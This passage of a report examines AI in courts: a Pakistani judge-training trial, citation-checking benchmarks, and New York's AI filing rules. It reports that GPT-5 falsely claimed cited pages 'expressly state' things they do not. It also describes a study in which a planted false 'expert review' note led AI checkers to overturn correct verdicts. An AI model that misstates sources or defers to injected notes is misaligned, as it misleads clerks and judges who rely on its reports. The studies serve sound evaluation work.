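Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had been in the first targeted course, in March 2024. They estimate that courts in a district with the median share, 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases that year, or 6.3% of the average. These judges got both the tool and the course, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of either.

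The effect is surprisingly large, given that trained judges opened the tool about 60 times in 40 weeks. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases (6.3 ÷ 20 = 31.5%). Other judges may have contributed. *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the trial's analysis plan, scheduled the 492 judges in the original comparison group to get the same tool and course in September 2024, before the year's statistics closed.

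A district's share of trained judges depended on how many had signed up as well as on the random draw, so districts with keener judges might have sped up even without the course. The researchers found little sign of such a difference in earlier years, which makes this explanation less likely, but they have only one year of statistics after the course.

Mehmood and colleagues assessed quality partly by the number of appeals per resolved case, which fell by less than 1% for a typical increase in the share of trained judges. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts will take years to observe. An invented precedent also leads to an appeal only if the losing side notices it.

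The other evidence comes from judgments that participants submitted through the courses. Their length, readability and number of legal references showed no clear change. A language model, GPT-5-mini, compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge. It picked the later one as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted course, against 42% for those with neither. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other (71% and 73%). But the analysis covers only 259 judges, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

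Neither measure required looking up the cited cases or comparing the findings with the record, so a made-up precedent would have counted as a legal reference. The paper's main outcomes also do not include an audit of rulings for AI errors. The experiment shows that training changed how judges used AI and suggests that courts worked faster, but it does not show whether their rulings contained more or fewer errors.

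### How many faulty citations software finds

Liu and colleagues tested checking software more directly, using 390 short texts from their benchmark of 1,300. The benchmark contains 1,000 excerpts from lawyers' briefs written before ChatGPT, half of them with planted errors. The other 300 texts are the model-written holdings mentioned earlier, most of them wrong. The software could search a case database and the web and read judgments, taking up to 30 steps per text.

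GPT-5's recall, the share of errors it found, was the 84.4% mentioned earlier, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of alarms that are real errors:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

P = (F1 × R) ÷ (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

This matches the 40.8% the paper reports. For every 100 errors in the texts, GPT-5 raised about 84 correct alarms and 122 false ones. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

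By contrast, a newer system, Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code running the 2026 model Opus 4.8, was stronger on precision (76.1%) than on recall, finding only 62.8% of the errors. Its F1 score was higher than the earlier system's, at 68.8%, but that doesn't make it the better choice for a court. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, whereas a false alarm may take a clerk five minutes to check and a missed error may end up in a judgment.

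| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Wrong page references were hard to find partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the judgments the systems retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than both systems in the table and probably find more errors, but they will still need a database that contains the pages.

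Missing data also caused false alarms. The test set included 132 valid citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged two-thirds. Courts buying checking software should therefore ask which databases it can search.

More computing time should prevent some of GPT-5's misses. In an analysis of three types of error, 36.7% of the misses happened because the system reached its 30-step limit. But checking a full brief is a much bigger job than checking these excerpts. The typical excerpt contained two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

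### Real cases that do not support the claim

Software has more trouble detecting when a real case on the right subject does not support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this task. Each model received a paragraph from a judgment or brief and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim. The missing page numbers that hampered the other benchmark were therefore not a problem.

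The models detected the change 93% to 100% of the time when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. When he changed only the page, they detected it just 37% to 61% of the time in judgments and 52% to 83% in briefs. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the intended answers 84% to 88% of the time, so some apparent misses may have been acceptable citations.

One test passage quoted a case about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, where the court discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with words that are not on the page. In roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. The software's explanation could easily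 reassure a clerk who reads it instead of the page.

An ordinary text search would have exposed many of these errors. In 92% of GPT-5's misses where the claim included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. The Los Angeles assistant already uses such a search to discard quotations it can't find. A search will also flag harmless changes, such as a word in square brackets, but a person can check those quickly.

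False alarms limit the models' usefulness for longer documents. Suppose a judgment has 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured for judgments, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch three of the five errors but also flag about 12 correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about four correct citations but catch fewer than two of the errors.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. With this prompt, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in judgments, up from 55.5%, but the share of sound citations it flagged also rose, from 11.6% to 16.9%. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall, not more selective. This conclusion fits the weakest models best. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, caught 15 percentage points more of the errors,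 while its false-alarm rate rose by only one point.

### When the checker receives wrong information

Courts may connect checking software to a record of which laws and judgments are still in force. Such records have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether AI checkers notice these gaps, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The checker received an answer that cited the old standard, along with the title, date and summary of both the old standard and its replacement.

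With a correct record, the checkers caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. GPT-5.5 caught nine of these 24 outdated citations with the faulty record, but 23 with only the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught one with the faulty record and 23 without it. The other two models also did worse with the faulty record.

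When the checkers were warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four models again caught most of the errors they had begun to miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a later document had only updated. The test used technical standards, not statutes, and the models saw summaries instead of full texts. Still, a legal database that adds amendments late has the same kind of gap. If a court's software relies on that database, the software's approval may provide no more assurance than an ordinary lookup.

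An AI checker can also give too much weight to someone else's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four models to judge whether another AI system had completed a task. The checkers could run code, open files and query databases. They were then given a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the model and the tasks.

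In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The checker confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still marked the work as failed because of the note that it was incomplete. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude models, the model likewise found the right answer and then deferred to the note. These models were also more likely to change their verdict in runs where they investigated for longer, so asking them to look harder may not help.

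For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harmful changes fell from 18% to 5% when the researchers added one line telling the checker that earlier reviews might be wrong and that it should reach its own conclusion. Helpful changes, where a note had led to the correction of a mistaken verdict, also fell, from 30% to 12%. The researchers knew what kind of note the line had to counter when they wrote it.

None of these tasks involved legal work, and a false note of failure usually had more effect than a false note of success. The more likely problem in chambers is a false note of success, such as "Our senior clerk has checked these citations. Please confirm." That sentence is easy to leave out of the prompt, and the clerk can compare the two results afterwards.

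### New York's rules and the missing evidence

In March 2026, New York's court system adopted Part 161, a rule on AI in filings. It permits AI and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Judges who adopt the model rule require lawyers and people representing themselves to understand their tool's "capabilities and limitations", "carefully review" what they file, and make sure it contains no invented cases. An interim policy for judges and court staff requires AI training for the whole workforce and treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing.

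Williams argues that these rules substitute process for evidence. A clerk with one hour to check an AI memo could look up 20 citations, read three judgments closely or search for a missing case. The rules require care but don't provide the figures the clerk needs to choose well: how often the tool makes each kind of error, how much harm that error does and how likely a reader is to notice it.

The people who have to check how often AI tools make errors are poorly placed to do so. A state bar association report directs legal aid organisations to set their own error rates, and experts it quotes tell courts to find or run their own tests. Williams objects that such tests are small, use different methods, so nobody can combine the results, and become outdated when the model changes. He wants computer scientists to build shared tests for particular legal tasks, and software that lets a court run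 the same tests on its own confidential files.

The gap is smaller than Williams suggests. The citation benchmarks measure how often software misses several kinds of error, and the Los Angeles trial measured how often reviewers missed them. But neither shows how many errors a New York judge's clerk will miss in an AI research memo, which is the figure the rules depend on most.

There is a good case for procedural rules even without that figure. Looking up a citation takes minutes, and a fake case in a judgment can do serious harm, so checking is worthwhile whether the tool invents one citation in 20 or one in 200. A clear duty to check also makes someone responsible and gives a court grounds to act when nobody checked. In Mississippi and New Jersey, the faulty drafts reached the docket because they did not go through the usual review, and better error rates would not have prevented that.

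Rules can also stay useful after the evidence about a particular model is out of date. By the time a court has measured one model's error rate, its staff may be using another, but they still have a duty to open the source. A rule that requires staff to record the errors they find can help produce the evidence that Williams wants.

This defence works best for quick checks with a clear result. It is weaker for a duty to "carefully review" a long memo, because reading every judgment and repeating the research could take longer than working without AI. Someone has to decide which checks to leave out, and without evidence they can only guess.

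### Which office rules have been tested?

Training has the strongest evidence of the common office rules, but the evidence is about how people use AI, not how many errors they catch. The Pakistani judges had also volunteered, and the course offered them certificates and, for the top 1%, an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. A compulsory course for reluctant staff may change less. Courts also order training after something has gone wrong, as in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where the lawyer had to attend courses on AI tools. Williams regards this as another substitute for evidence.

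No study discussed so far measures how many extra AI errors a second reader finds in a judge's chambers. Readers often miss the same errors, which limits how much a second one helps. If each reader missed 40% of errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 16%. Suppose instead that the first reader misses 40 of 100 errors, and 30 of those are precedents or facts that the memo leaves out. A second reader who also checks only the memo will miss the same 30. If that reader catches 60% of the other ten, 34 errors remain. The second reader should therefore do something different, such as searching the law or reading the file before seeing the memo.

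The studies discussed here also did not test attaching a copy of every cited case, as Wingate's chambers now do. Attaching copies should expose nonexistent cases, but it does much less to catch a real case that doesn't support the claim. Requiring staff to mark the supporting passage on each copy would force someone to look for it and let the judge check the claim without reading 80 pages. This idea has some indirect support from the experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. A marked passage can still mislead if the next paragraph contains an exception.

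Whether a list of approved tools reduces errors depends on what the court tests before approving them, and New York's approval covers only technological safety. The Pakistani trial did not compare JudgeGPT with an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much a purpose-built tool helps. In the same trial, Mehmood and colleagues found that 55% of surveyed judges without access to JudgeGPT used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Nobody had banned those other tools, but a court that publishes a list should not assume that staff use only what is on it.
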